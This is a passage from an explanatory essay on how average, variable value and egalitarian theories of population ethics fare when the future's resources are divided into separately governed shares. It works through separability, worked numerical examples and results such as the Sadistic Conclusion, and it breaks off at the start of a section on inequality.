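# Average, egalitarian and rank-weighted theories of value in a future divided into shares

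## Dividing the future into shares, and the condition that makes it work

A share-based settlement is an agreement that divides future resources among people with rival moral views and lets each party run its share by its own values. A share is the territory, stars or energy that one party controls. The subject draws on bargaining theory, which studies the terms that parties with different aims can reach, and on population ethics, which compares outcomes containing different numbers of people. Such a settlement works best when each party can judge how good its own share is without looking at the others. People with some moral views can do this, but those who care about average welfare, equality, or a person's rank among everyone alive cannot, and their presence makes a division harder to design and perhaps harder to keep.

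*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, gives a simple example of a society in which most people hold fairly ordinary moral views. A smaller group accepts total utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is better the greater its sum of welfare. The majority turns the Milky Way into a "common-sense utopia", and the total utilitarians, or totalists, build their own utopia in all the other reachable galaxies. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* describes a common-sense utopia as having a hundred billion people alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, all of them wonderfully happy. One galaxy has ample room for that, so the majority loses almost nothing by giving up the rest, and the totalists lose almost nothing by giving up one galaxy among a great many. Both groups get a future close to the best possible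 by their own standards. Moorhouse and MacAskill, like the other recent writers on such divisions, have in mind the period after advanced AI arrives, when it might bring distant galaxies within reach and make contracts that nobody can break.

### Why people who disagree would divide

Dividing the future into shares is attractive because groups can trade. A multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin bearing Julius Caesar's portrait can acquire most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most sellers would rather have the money. Similarly, a small group of totalists might end up with most of the galaxies if few other people want them. Forethought lists several differences that would give groups something to trade. Some may want rocky planets in habitable zones, some may want to preserve beautiful regions of space, and some may attach special value to our own solar system.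 Groups may also differ in how soon they want resources, or in how willing they are to gamble on a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled.

People can also compromise without dividing resources. Those who care only about bliss and those who care mainly about wisdom could found one society whose members are both blissful and wise, and so get most of what they want from the same resources. But this requires a way of life that satisfies both parties. Dividing the resources requires much less, since neither party has to like, or even understand, what the other builds.

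The October 2025 essay *Stratified Utopia* develops the idea in more detail. It contrasts "mundane" values, such as raising children, weekend parties and the admiration of one's peers, with "exotic" values, such as maximising total wellbeing. Mundane values mostly concern Earth and the near future, and modest resources can satisfy them. Exotic values call for as much as possible, at any place or time. The essay therefore describes a future in which space is divided into shells around the Earth. The innermost shell holds the present world without factory farming and extreme poverty. Further out are longer lives, material abundance, redesigned bodies and simulated worlds. The outermost shell contains matter arranged for welfare, or for some idealised value, in forms that people today might not recognise as lives. By the essay's figures, 1% of the cosmos is enough to achieve 99% of what is possible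 for mundane values, and the rest is enough to achieve 99% of what is possible for exotic ones.

A calculation in the essay shows how bargaining could lead to this separation. Let x be the fraction of nearby resources that goes to the exotic party, and y the fraction of distant resources that does. The mundane party's utility is 100(1 − x) + (1 − y), and the exotic party's is x + 100y. If they split everything evenly, each gets 50.5. If the mundane party takes everything nearby and the exotic party takes everything distant, each gets 100. Two standard theories of fair bargaining both select this full separation. The Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same proportion of the most it could hope to gain. The author expects markets, and even wars, to push the same way, because resources tend to go to whoever will give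 up most for them. The separation also has a moral appeal, which the author calls the Nothing-To-Mourn Principle: nobody who pictures the best future should find in it the loss of something they love.

The author nevertheless puts the likelihood of a stratified utopia at only about 5%. That figure is the product of four guesses: 75% that resources go to those who value them most, 50% that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the allocation happens, 45% that they still call for different resources by then, and, lowest of all, 30% that the arrangement lasts. The author rightly calls the multiplication naive, since the factors are probably not independent. If people with ordinary tastes came to want distant galaxies, the parties would be less compatible and the arrangement would be less likely to last.

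The gains shrink when two parties want the same things. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* has a toy model with three kinds of people. "Easygoers" want a pleasant Milky Way and care little about the rest. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse flourishing beings. "Rivals" want just as much space for some incompatible purpose, perhaps keeping it pristine. In an auction, the easygoers bid up the price of nearby resources, and the other two groups split the cheap distant ones. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals of equal wealth, the bodhisattvas achieve B/(B + R) of the value possible by their own standards. They lose almost nothing to the easygoers, but they lose every galaxy that a rival holds. Moorhouse and MacAskill likewise doubt that trade offers much to parties whose views are all linear in resources (twice the resources, twice the value) and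 who do not discount the future.

Even where trade does little, these models make the generous assumption that each party's utility depends only on its own share. The formulas in *Stratified Utopia* include only the resources each party holds, so what happens in the distant galaxies doesn't affect the mundane party's utility. The auction model assumes that a rival's galaxy is worth nothing to a bodhisattva, whatever the rival does there, and that the bodhisattva's own galaxies are worth the same whatever their neighbours contain.

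A reader's comment beneath *Stratified Utopia* disputed part of this assumption, objecting that some people's utopias are disasters by other people's standards. One person sees wild nature as a pit of suffering, while another would regard life in an environment run by AI as a kind of torture. The author replied that compatibility is a claim about the values people actually hold, and admitted to having no good answer for a view on which any suffering on Earth spoils the outcome. *Stratified Utopia* itself considers a different difficulty, that someone who wants to outrank their neighbours might grab distant galaxies for status. It answers that status follows price more than quantity, so scarce land near Earth would confer more of it, and that a race for rank wastes everyone's resources, which gives the parties a reason to prevent one. These answers concern how much space a status-seeker would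 take, so they don't help with a moral view on which the goodness of one population depends on how it compares with another. Identifying the views with that feature requires some exact terms.

### Welfare levels, populations and separability

A welfare level is a number for how well a life goes as a whole for the one who lives it. A life at level zero is neutral, meaning that it is as good for that person as having no experiences at all. A population is a list of how many lives there are at each welfare level, so "1 billion lives at 90" describes one completely. An axiology is a theory that ranks whole outcomes from better to worse, and all the axiologies discussed here rank them by their populations alone. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, write X(w) for the number of lives in population X at welfare level w. The size of X is the sum of X(w) over all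 levels, its total welfare is the sum of X(w) × w, and its average welfare is the total divided by the size. They write X + Z for the population that combines the lives in X and Z.

An axiology is separable if, for any populations X, Y and Z,

X + Z is better than Y + Z exactly when X is better than Y.

Let X and Y be two plans that a party to the settlement could adopt for its own share, and let Z be everyone in all the other shares. The people in Z will exist at the same welfare levels whichever plan the party chooses. If the party's axiology is separable, the party can therefore ignore them and choose between X and Y as though its share were the whole universe.

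An axiology is additive if it ranks populations by a value V of the form

V(X) = the sum, over all welfare levels w, of X(w) × f(w),

where f is a fixed function from welfare levels to numbers. Each life contributes f(w) whatever other lives exist. Total utilitarianism is the plainest case, with f(w) = w. Additivity implies separability, because V(X + Z) = V(X) + V(Z), and V(Z) cancels when one compares X + Z with Y + Z.

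Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, illustrate the condition with a family. A parent can devote resources to a disabled child, giving parent and child lifetime welfare of 6 and 5. Alternatively, the parent can have a second child and spend the resources on that one, giving the parent 6, the disabled child 0 and the second child 6. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who is long dead and equally well off either way. A totalist compares 11 with 12 and prefers having the second child, and adding Euclid's welfare to both totals doesn't change this. Many people may find that verdict wrong, as Blackorby and colleagues themselves remark, but it doesn't depend on Euclid's welfare. Under average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by welfare per life, the right choice depends on how well Euclid lived.

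Blackorby and colleagues give another example that is very nearly a share-based settlement. A group of humans leaves Earth, travels for generations and founds a colony around a distant star. The colonists lose contact with Earth, and neither group can affect the other. How much the colonists must know about Earth to decide what is best for the colony depends on their axiology. If it satisfies existence independence, which is another name for separability, they need to know nothing. Under a weaker condition, utility independence, the welfare of unaffected people is irrelevant but their number is not, so the colonists would need to know that number. Under the weakest condition, which covers only comparisons between populations of equal size, they might need to know both the number of unaffected people and their welfare levels, as is the case with average utilitarianism.

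The usual case for separability is that the alternative seems strange. Whether it is good to have a child does not seem to depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection to average utilitarianism. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, extend it to individuals in galaxies so distant that no message could travel between us within a human lifetime. They see no reason why merely existing at the same time as us would make these individuals more relevant than the Egyptians. Distant shares of a divided cosmos could be in the same position. But the argument appeals to intuition, and Tarsney and colleagues do not claim that it rules out every departure from separability. A parent could sensibly consider, for example, whether a child would be much worse off than others in its own community.

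### Which axiologies are separable

Separability turns out to be a demanding condition. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, state the central theorem, which they had proved in a paper of 1998. It concerns axiologies that look only at welfare and that rank every pair of populations consistently. Suppose such an axiology also satisfies these axioms:

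- Anonymity: exchanging welfare levels between people leaves the outcome exactly as good.
- Strong Pareto: for a fixed number of people, if nobody's welfare is lower and somebody's is higher, the outcome is better.
- Continuity: for a fixed number of people, tiny changes in welfare do not produce sudden jumps in the ranking.
- Weak existence of critical levels: for at least one population there is a welfare level at which an extra person would make the outcome neither better nor worse.
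- Existence independence: the ranking of two outcomes does not depend on people who exist in both at the same welfare levels, or on whether there are any such people.

The only axiologies that satisfy all five are the ones that Blackorby and colleagues call critical-level generalized utilitarian. On these, the value of a population with welfare levels u₁, u₂, …, uₙ is

[g(u₁) − g(α)] + [g(u₂) − g(α)] + … + [g(uₙ) − g(α)],

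where α is a fixed critical level and g is a continuous, increasing function with g(0) = 0.

The reason is roughly as follows. Among populations of one size, ignoring unaffected people forces the ranking to follow a sum of transformed welfare levels, and existence independence makes the transformation g the same for every size. Now suppose that adding a person at level α to some population leaves the outcome exactly as good. The original members are equally well off with and without the newcomer, so by existence independence the two outcomes remain equally good if any other group replaces those members. Hence α is the critical level for every population. To compare n people with a larger number m, we can add m − n people at level α to the smaller group, which doesn't change its value, and compare the two sums of transformed welfare. Subtracting m × g(α) from both sums gives the formula.

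The function g allows for more than plain critical-level utilitarianism, on which a life counts for its welfare minus α. That view is the special case in which g leaves welfare unchanged. If g flattens out as welfare rises, a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, which is a form of prioritarianism. Tarsney and colleagues correctly include total utilitarianism, critical-level utilitarianism and prioritarianism in the family of views that survive the theorem. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft in which MacAskill defends a non-separable axiology, describes the theorem as leaving only critical-level views, with total utilitarianism as the case where the critical level is zero. This description is too narrow if it means plain critical-level utilitarianism. Because prioritarianism also survives, a party to a settlement can give priority to the badly off and still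 plan its own share in isolation.

The theorem also leaves α open. Blackorby and colleagues want it to be positive, because setting it at zero leads to the repugnant conclusion that, for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. But a positive α has the awkward result of ranking some populations of bad lives above larger populations of mildly good ones. Population ethicists have argued over this choice for decades. A settlement does not depend on resolving it, since either answer gives a separable axiology. Giving up continuity would allow a few more separable views. Tarsney and Thomas mention one, critical-level leximin, which gives the worst off absolute priority and is not additive in their sense.

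### Concern for another share, and dependence on it

Someone who accepts separability can still care about what happens in other shares. Suppose that share A holds 1 billion people at welfare 90 and share B holds 99 billion people at welfare 10. Share A then contains 90 billion units of welfare and share B contains 990 billion. The table gives a totalist's valuation, in billions of units, for several things that B might contain.

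| What share B contains | Total with A | Total without A | What A adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 billion people at 10 | 1,080 | 990 | 90 |
| Nobody | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 99 billion people at 50 | 5,040 | 4,950 | 90 |
| 99 billion people at −10 | −900 | −990 | 90 |

The values in the last column stay the same. Whatever B contained, a totalist in charge of A would choose to support 2 billion people there at welfare 50 if that were possible, because 100 billion is more than 90 billion. The totalist still has strong reason to care about B, since raising each person there by a single unit would add 99 billion, more than A's current total. Concern for another share, in this sense, is a preference that its holders use it differently.

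A party can strongly object to what happens in another share. A critical-level utilitarian with α = 20, for example, values share A at 1 billion × (90 − 20), or 70 billion, and share B at 99 billion × (10 − 20), or −990 billion. This person would much rather B were empty, and so has a reason to offer B's owners a trade, while those owners have something to threaten. But the person has no reason to run A differently, because 1 billion people at 90 beats 2 billion at 50, by 70 billion to 60 billion, whatever happens in B.

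One share depends on another when the best use of the first share, or its value, varies with what the second contains. Changing the second share can then raise the first share's value more than any change to the first share would.

The worth of a share can vary even when the best plan for it does not. Suppose a party ranks outcomes by total welfare but values extra welfare less as the total grows, so that a total of T billion has value 100T/(100 + T), which approaches 100 as T increases. If B is empty, the 90 billion units of welfare in A are worth 47.4. If B already holds its 990 billion, the same welfare in A raises the value from 90.8 to 91.5, a gain of only 0.7. More welfare in A is still better than less, so the ranking of plans is separable. But the party would give up A in exchange for far less, or stake it on a far worse gamble, if B were full than if it were empty. Separability guarantees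 only that the party's ranking of plans for A does not depend on B. For the worth of the share to stay fixed as well, the value that guides the party's trades and gambles must itself be additive.

The best plan can change as well, and *The Saturation View* describes an axiology on which it does. MacAskill proposes that variety has value in its own right, so that near-duplicates of a life or an experience add less and less once there are many of them. In a simplified version, the value of each kind of life is 100T/(100 + T), where T is the total welfare of lives of that kind in billions, and these values are added up. Suppose A's owners can create 1 billion lives of kind K at welfare 90, or 1 billion of a quite different kind, L, at welfare 80. If B is empty, K is the better choice, at 47.4 against 44.4. Now suppose B contains 99 billion people, all living lives of kind K at welfare 10. Another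 billion such lives in A would add only 0.7, while lives of kind L would still add 44.4, so A's owners should switch to L even though the people they create will be worse off. They might do better still by asking B's owners to change. If everyone in B lived a life of some third kind, still at welfare 10, A's owners could go back to K, and the two shares together would be worth 138.2, compared with at most 135.3 without B's cooperation.

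A totalist can also find larger gains in B than in A, as the 99 billion units showed, but those gains lie in B, and A still adds its 90 billion. On the variety view, the change among A's neighbours improves A's own contribution even though no life in A changes.

These numbers are more extreme than what MacAskill has in mind. On his default version, duplication makes little difference until the number of very similar lives or experiences is large, and each kind overlaps with only a tiny part of the possible range. Two shares with quite different inhabitants would then hardly affect each other, and their combined value would be close to the sum of their separate values. If we average over everyone, the shares affect each other however different their inhabitants are, because every life in B enters the same average as the lives in A.

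## Average welfare: how other people's numbers dilute a good share

Average utilitarianism ranks populations by V(X) = (total welfare of X) ÷ (size of X). An empty population has no average, so the view doesn't rank a world without people. When two populations are equally large, averagists and totalists agree about which is better, because dividing both totals by the same number doesn't change which is larger. They disagree only when the populations differ in size, which they could do by a great deal in a divided future, since each party decides how many people will live in its own share.

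Philosophers discuss this view more often than they accept it. Tarsney and Thomas name three defenders: the ecologist Garrett Hardin, the economist John Harsanyi and, more recently, Pressman, in *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism* (2015). Arrhenius writes in *Future Generations* (2000) that it is the most popular theory among welfare economists.

The main attraction of the average view is that it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. The philosopher Derek Parfit formulated this conclusion in 1984, and it says that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). Totalists have to accept this because a large enough population of such lives has more total welfare. For example, 10 billion people at welfare 90 have a total of 900 billion units,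 while 901 billion people at welfare 1 have 901 billion. Averagists compare 90 with 1, so they prefer the first population no matter how many people the second contains.

Averagists must accept what Arrhenius calls the Reversed Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any population with very high welfare, a single person with slightly higher welfare would be better. For example, one person at 91 is better than ten billion at 90. An averagist with sole control of the universe would therefore need very little of its resources.

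### Which lives enter the average

A common objection is that averagists should want to kill anyone who is worse off than average, since this would raise the average among those who remain. *Average Utilitarianisms* (Hurka 1982) showed that this is true of some versions of the view but not others. On what we can call the lifetime version, one adds up the happiness in each life and averages the totals over everyone who ever lives. On the momentary version, one averages the happiness of the people alive at each moment and then adds up those averages over time.

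In Hurka's example, almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year and one person enjoys 900. On the momentary version, killing this very happy person is an improvement, because it raises the average at every later moment. On the lifetime version, it makes things worse, because the person's life counts toward the average either way and ending it early only reduces the happiness it contains.

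The lifetime version has a different awkward implication. Suppose lives up to now have averaged 100,000 units, and a change in the climate will reduce all future lives to 90,000. On Hurka's scale, each of those future lives would be 90 times as good as the best lives today. But they would lower the average, so the lifetime version implies that it would be better if humanity stopped having children and died out. The momentary version avoids this result because a happy future adds a great deal to the sum of averages, while a future without people adds nothing.

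Hurka distinguishes six versions that count every person and time in human history. If we also average over the moments within a life, for example, a person whose remaining years will be happy, but less happy than the years before, would do better to die now. Tarsney and Thomas find the lifetime version the most plausible, and it fits the definition of a welfare level as a number for a whole life. From here on, "average utilitarianism" means the lifetime version.

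An averagist might still leave out the past and average only over present and future people. Hurka points out that some versions of this view also favour killing people with below-average welfare. Such views can also bring people who share them into conflict, as in an example from Tarsney and Thomas. Two planners choose one after the other, and each wants the highest average among people alive from the time of their own choice onwards. The earlier planner can create either a person at welfare 0, who will die before the later planner chooses, or a person at −1, who will live in the later period. The later planner can then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

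If the earlier planner creates the person at 0, the later planner ignores that life and creates one person at 6. The earlier planner, who counts both lives, gets an average of 3. If the earlier planner creates the person at −1, the later planner counts that life too. Adding three people at 5 then gives an average of 3.5, while adding one person at 6 gives 2.5, so the later planner creates the three. The earlier planner prefers 3.5 to 3, so it creates the person at −1. Yet both planners would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5 to this outcome. Averaging over all lives ever lived prevents this conflict, because both planners then rank whole outcomes the same way.

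### How share B dilutes share A

Let share A again hold 1 billion people at welfare 90, and share B 99 billion people at welfare 10. The calculations with these two shares are invented illustrations, not estimates from the literature. The average in A alone is 90. With B included, 100 billion people have 1,080 billion units between them, and the average is 10.8. In general, if a fraction s of all people live in A,

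overall average = s × (average in A) + (1 − s) × (average in B).

Here s is 1%, so only a hundredth of any improvement in A's average reaches the overall average. Raising everyone in A from 90 to 100 adds 0.1, while raising everyone in B by a single unit adds 0.99, nearly ten times as much. If B held only a tenth as many people, still at 10, the overall average would rise from 10.8 to 17.3. It would also be 17.3 if B stayed as it was and A held ten times as many people, because only the proportions matter.

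The next table gives the averagist's valuation of share A beside several possible neighbours.

| What share B contains | Average with A | Average without A | What A adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 billion people at 10 | 10.8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 9.9 billion people at 10 | 17.3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 99 billion people at 50 | 50.4 | 50 | 0.4 |
| 99 billion people at −10 | −9 | −10 | 1 |
| 99 billion people at 95 | 94.95 | 95 | −0.05 |

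A totalist counts A as adding 90 billion units whatever B contains, but for an averagist, A's value also depends on how many people live in B and how well off they are. If B has 99 billion people at 95, the averagist concludes that A's billion excellent lives, at 90, make the world slightly worse because they lower the average.

The effect of a new life follows from the formula. Suppose n people have average welfare m, and one more person comes into existence at welfare w. Total welfare becomes nm + w, and the average changes by

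(w − m) ÷ (n + 1).

This is positive only when w is greater than m, so a new life helps only if it is better than the current average. Adding a billion people at welfare 50 to share A lowers the average from 90 to 70 if A is alone, but raises it from 10.8 to 11.2 if A is beside B.

B's population can therefore change the best plan for A. Suppose A's resources could support either 1 billion people at 90 or 3 billion at 50. If A were the only share, an averagist would choose the smaller population, since its average is higher. Once B is included, the overall average is 10.8 with the smaller population and 11.2 with the larger, so the averagist should choose the larger. This is a failure of separability, but it arises only when plans differ in how many people they create. If two plans for A create equally many people, the one with more total welfare is better whatever B contains, so an averagist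 can choose between them without knowing anything about other shares.

The rule also conflicts with what Parfit called the Mere Addition Principle, that adding people with lives worth living, without affecting anyone else, doesn't make an outcome worse. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, give the example of a professor living comfortably in a rich country today. Averagism implies that adding this person to a world with one slightly better-off inhabitant makes that world worse. It also implies that adding the professor to the actual world makes it worse if humanity's future is long and very happy. Greaves observes in *Population axiology* that many philosophers are willing to reject the Mere Addition Principle, but she still finds it puzzling that extra people who are glad to be alive, and who harm nobody, could make things worse.

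The threshold for a worthwhile life changes as people join the population, but it hardly changes if other shares hold so many people that nothing in A affects the average much. In that case, an averagist plans A almost as a critical-level utilitarian would.

### How a modest appetite grows

An averagist with no neighbours looks like an ideal party to a settlement, because more territory is useful to them only if it makes individual lives better, and a few planets might do that as well as a galaxy. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people at welfare 1. On average utilitarianism, raising them all to 2 is better than adding any number of people at 1.5, because the additions would always leave the average below 1.5.

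The presence of B changes this. Let n be the number of people in A, in billions, all at welfare 90. The overall average is then

(90n + 990) ÷ (n + 99), which equals 10 + 80 × n ÷ (n + 99).

With n = 1 the average is 10.8, with n = 10 it is 17.3, and with n = 50 it is 36.8. It reaches 50, halfway between B's level and A's, only at n = 99, when A has as many people as B. The average grows almost linearly while n is small. Each additional billion people adds about 0.8 at first, and the first ten billion add 7.3 in total, compared with 8.1 if growth continued at its initial rate.

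Raising the average close to 90 takes far more people. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) counts a future as near-best if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one. If the best feasible average is 90, a near-best future for the averagist needs an average of at least 81. One person at 81 would be enough without B, but with B, A needs 781 billion people at 90, nearly eight times B's population.

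These figures assume that A grows into territory nobody else is using. If each billion people in A instead displaces a billion in B, the average is 10 + 0.8n. It rises in a straight line from n = 1 to n = 100, where B has disappeared and the average is 90, so the last billion is worth as much to the averagist as the first.

*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* describes a more general version of this effect. Some views put an upper limit on the value of the universe as a whole. If the universe is large, any one civilisation can change that value only a little, and over such a small range even a curve that eventually flattens out is close to a straight line. People with these views therefore want resources in roughly the way a totalist does, although the limit might suggest that a modest amount would satisfy them. The same is true of an averagist whose limit is the highest possible welfare of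 an individual life.

This affects the bargains in the earlier models. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, the majority could leave the distant galaxies to the totalists because it had little use for them. An averagist in that majority would have little use for the galaxies while they were empty, but would have reason to compete for them once totalists filled them with people at a lower welfare level. The potential gain depends on how well those people lived. If everyone in B were at 89, expansion by A could not raise the average by more than 1, so the averagist would have little reason to compete.

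### What an averagist would ask of B

The average can be raised by expanding A or by changing B. If B stays the same, A has to grow from 1 billion people to 99 billion to bring the average to 50. If A stays the same, B's owners could reach that average by raising their people's welfare from 10 to 49.6, or by having 1 billion people instead of 99 billion. Which of these an averagist would seek depends on what each would require. Halving B's population raises the average only from 10.8 to 11.6, whereas doubling its people's welfare to 20 raises it to 20.7. An averagist should therefore usually prefer better lives in B to modest cuts in its population, if B's owners are equally willing to provide either.

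The averagist would most like B to contain nobody, because territory without people doesn't enter the average, however large it is. A neighbour who wants to keep galaxies pristine is therefore ideal for the averagist, though a rival to those who want to fill them with life. A totalist neighbour is much less convenient, and any deal between them would have to compensate the totalist for creating fewer people.

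An averagist would want such a deal on numbers before B's owners settle there. On the lifetime version, everyone who ever lives in B counts in the average, even if B's population later dies out. If they died young, the average would be lower than if they had lived out their lives. An averagist therefore gains nothing from B's collapse once people have lived there. Averaging over each share separately would remove the need for an agreement, but an averagist would need some reason to ignore people in the other shares.

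### Preferring misery to mild happiness

Now suppose that B's owners will create either 99 billion people at welfare 10, whose lives are all worth living, or 1 billion people at −50, whose lives are terrible. The mildly happy population would lower the overall average from 90 to 10.8, while the miserable one would lower it to (90 − 50) ÷ 2, or 20. The averagist therefore prefers the miserable population, and in a negotiation would have more reason to stop B's owners creating the 99 billion mildly happy people than to stop them creating the billion miserable ones.

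Arrhenius uses the name "Sadistic Conclusion" for this kind of result, where adding people with negative welfare can be better than adding people with positive welfare. His own example starts with one person at welfare 11. Adding nine people at 1 lowers the average to 2, while adding one person at −3 lowers it only to 4.

Arrhenius proves that the problem arises even when the positive lives are excellent and the negative ones are terrible. However many people have terrible lives, and however bad those lives are, adding them to a large and happy enough population lowers the average only a little. Adding enough people who are very well off, but slightly below the average, lowers it more. For instance, if 28 billion people live at 90, adding a billion at −50 brings the average to 85.2, while adding 30 billion at 80 brings it to 84.8. An averagist should therefore prefer adding the billion people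 in misery to adding the 30 billion with excellent lives.

When the average is negative, averagism implies that creating more suffering can be an improvement in itself. Arrhenius cites a case of Parfit's in which sadistic tyrants make most people's lives much worse than nothing. If these people have children, the tyrants will make the children suffer slightly less than their parents. The children's lives would raise the average, so an averagist must conclude that it would be better for them to exist.

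Average utilitarianism can also lead the owners of a share to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose B holds 99 billion people at welfare −10. If A's owners create 1 billion people at 90, the overall average is −9. If they instead create 2 trillion people at 1, it is about 0.5. An averagist in charge of A should therefore prefer the vast population of lives barely worth living. Tarsney and Thomas call this result Repugnant Addition. Average utilitarianism still avoids the Repugnant Conclusion when one compares whole worlds, but the owners of a share choose only what to add to a world. This is a serious problem for anyone who became an averagist to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and now has to plan a share.

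Averagists have several possible replies. One is to defend some instances of the Sadistic Conclusion directly, as the philosopher Erik Carlson does in a passage Arrhenius quotes. Imagine two worlds that share a large population of people with excellent lives, where the first also contains one person just below zero and the second an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living. In the first world almost everyone is very well off and nobody suffers greatly, and Carlson thinks it reasonable to call it better. Arrhenius suspects that this judgement comes from treating lives barely worth living as though they were bad for the people who live them. Even if Carlson is right, his defence doesn't cover the billion people at −50, who suffer greatly and make up half of their world.

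Another reply is that rival views have comparable problems. *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism* opens by observing that seemingly every theory of population ethics has unpalatable implications. Critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of 20 also ranks the miserable population in B (−70 billion) above the mildly happy one (−990 billion). Greaves notes that any view of this kind with a positive critical level implies the Sadistic Conclusion. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, Arrhenius (2000) proved that every axiology based on welfare alone that meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three counterintuitive implications: the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion, or that a less equal population with no more welfare can be better.

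This reply has some force, since nobody can avoid every unwelcome result. But critical-level utilitarians at least always count a life at −50 as a loss. Averagists count it as a gain or a loss depending on how everyone else is doing. They also face versions of both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion when they choose what to add to an existing population.

Averagists can also point out that a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine what anyone may do. They could consistently hold that nobody may create miserable people, even when doing so would raise the average. But as Greaves says, people who accept limits on how one may promote the good still need an account of which outcomes are better. Such a limit would be reassuring about the averagist's own conduct in A, but it wouldn't change which populations the averagist would prefer in B, or what the averagist would give up to influence the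 choice.

### Views between the total and the average

Some philosophers have looked for a compromise between the two views. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, starts from the thought that adding people is more valuable when there are few of them than when there are many. Variable value views, as philosophers now call them, express this thought by multiplying the average by a function of population size:

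V(X) = (average welfare of X) × g(size of X),

where g rises with population size, but ever more slowly, and never exceeds some upper limit. When the population is small, g is nearly proportional to its size, and the value is close to a fixed multiple of total welfare. When the population is very large, g barely changes, and the ranking is close to the averagist's.

*What Should We Do About Future Generations?* (Ng 1989) examines a version called Theory X′. For n people, g(n) is 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹, where k is between 0 and 1. This sum never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − k), so lives barely worth living can produce only a small amount of value, however many there are. The view therefore avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Ng didn't adopt it for impartial comparisons, however. He found the Repugnant Conclusion compelling and thought people should use total welfare.

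One simple choice is g(n) = n ÷ (n + 10), where n is the population in billions. The value of a population is then its total welfare divided by n + 10. Share A alone, with 1 billion people at welfare 90, has a value of 90 ÷ 11, or about 8.2. With B included, the value is 1,080 ÷ 110, or about 9.8. A holder of this view is therefore glad that B's 99 billion people exist, while an averagist would prefer B to be empty.

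Now suppose A grows to 10 billion people at 90. A alone has a value of 45, but A and B together have a value of only 15.9. B's people live exactly as before, but their existence is now a large loss because they join a bigger and happier population. On this formula, adding a life raises V whenever that life's welfare exceeds the current value of V. This threshold was 8.2 when A was small, below the welfare of 10 that B's people have, and it rose to 45 as A grew. Two parties with the same variable value view could therefore disagree about whether a third share should hold people, if each mistakenly counted only the people in its own share and the third.

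The demand for resources grows in much the same way as the averagist's. With everyone in A at 90, the value can approach 90 but never reach it. Bringing the value to 81 takes 90 billion people if A is alone and 871 billion if A is beside B. In a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a reader suggested multiplying average welfare by a concave function of population size, to capture the feeling that more of the same good things matters less and less. Someone replied that this is a variable value view, and warned that it becomes linear in practice unless one applies it only to the difference humanity makes.

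Variable value views also share averagism's problem with misery. Arrhenius takes k = 0.9 in Ng's formula and starts with one person at 100. Adding two people at 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94, so the view implies the Sadistic Conclusion even in a world of two or three people. In large populations, where g is close to its limit, the cases can be as extreme as they are for averagism.

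How close these views come to totalism depends on how fast g flattens out. Spears and Stefánsson try to constrain this by requiring that adding the well-off professor not make the actual world, past and future included, worse. One of the functions they consider is g(n) = n^α, with α between 0 and 1. With this function, adding one person at welfare w to a large population with average m doesn't make the world worse as long as α is at least 1 − w/m. If the future is so good that the average life is three times as good as the professor's, α has to be at least 0.67. If it is five times as good, α has to be at least 0.80.

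With α at 0.67, about 32 million people at welfare 0.1 are better than 1,000 people at 100. With α at 0.80, fewer than 6 million are enough. This function has no upper limit, so it implies the full Repugnant Conclusion for large enough numbers, and the calculation only shows how soon the repugnant cases begin. But Spears and Stefánsson extend the argument to any increasing function that flattens out, including those with a limit. Suppose there will be 10 trillion people in all, with lives on average ten times as good as a life we are sure it would be no loss to add. Then 10 trillion people at any positive welfare level are better than 10 billion people with lives nearly ten times as good.

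Someone could resist the argument by accepting that the professor's existence would be a loss. Otherwise, if someone holds a variable value view and their share contains a small fraction of all the people who ever live, they will rank most plans for that share nearly as a totalist would, and will want about as many galaxies.

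## Relative equality: the gap between shares as a loss in itself

If all 100 billion people in shares A and B lived at welfare 10.8, instead of 1 billion in A at 90 and 99 billion in B at 10, total welfare would still be 1,080 billion units and the average would still be 10.8. Totalists and averagists are therefore indifferent between the two futures. Egalitarians prefer the equal one, because nobody in it is worse off than anyone else.

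In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) calls the belief behind this preference the Principle of Equality, which holds that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. Inequality often has bad effects too, such as causing envy or putting some people in the power of others, and people with almost any moral view can object to those. Inequality between separate shares might have few such effects, but someone who accepts the principle counts the gap between A and B as a loss even if it affects nobody. Egalitarians disagree about whether this extends to societies that never have any contact.

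Parfit calls this view telic egalitarianism, because it concerns how good outcomes are. Deontic egalitarians care only about how people ought to act. They might object to a settlement that gave some parties unfairly small shares, but they would not object if the terms were fair and a gap opened later without anyone doing wrong. Telic egalitarians would still think the outcome worse because of the gap. From here on, "egalitarian" means a telic egalitarian.

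Equality can't plausibly be all that matters, since a future in which everyone is equally miserable would then be no worse than one in which everyone flourishes equally. Parfit therefore considers a pluralist, who thinks that more equality and more welfare both make an outcome better, and who must weigh one against the other.

### A penalty for inequality

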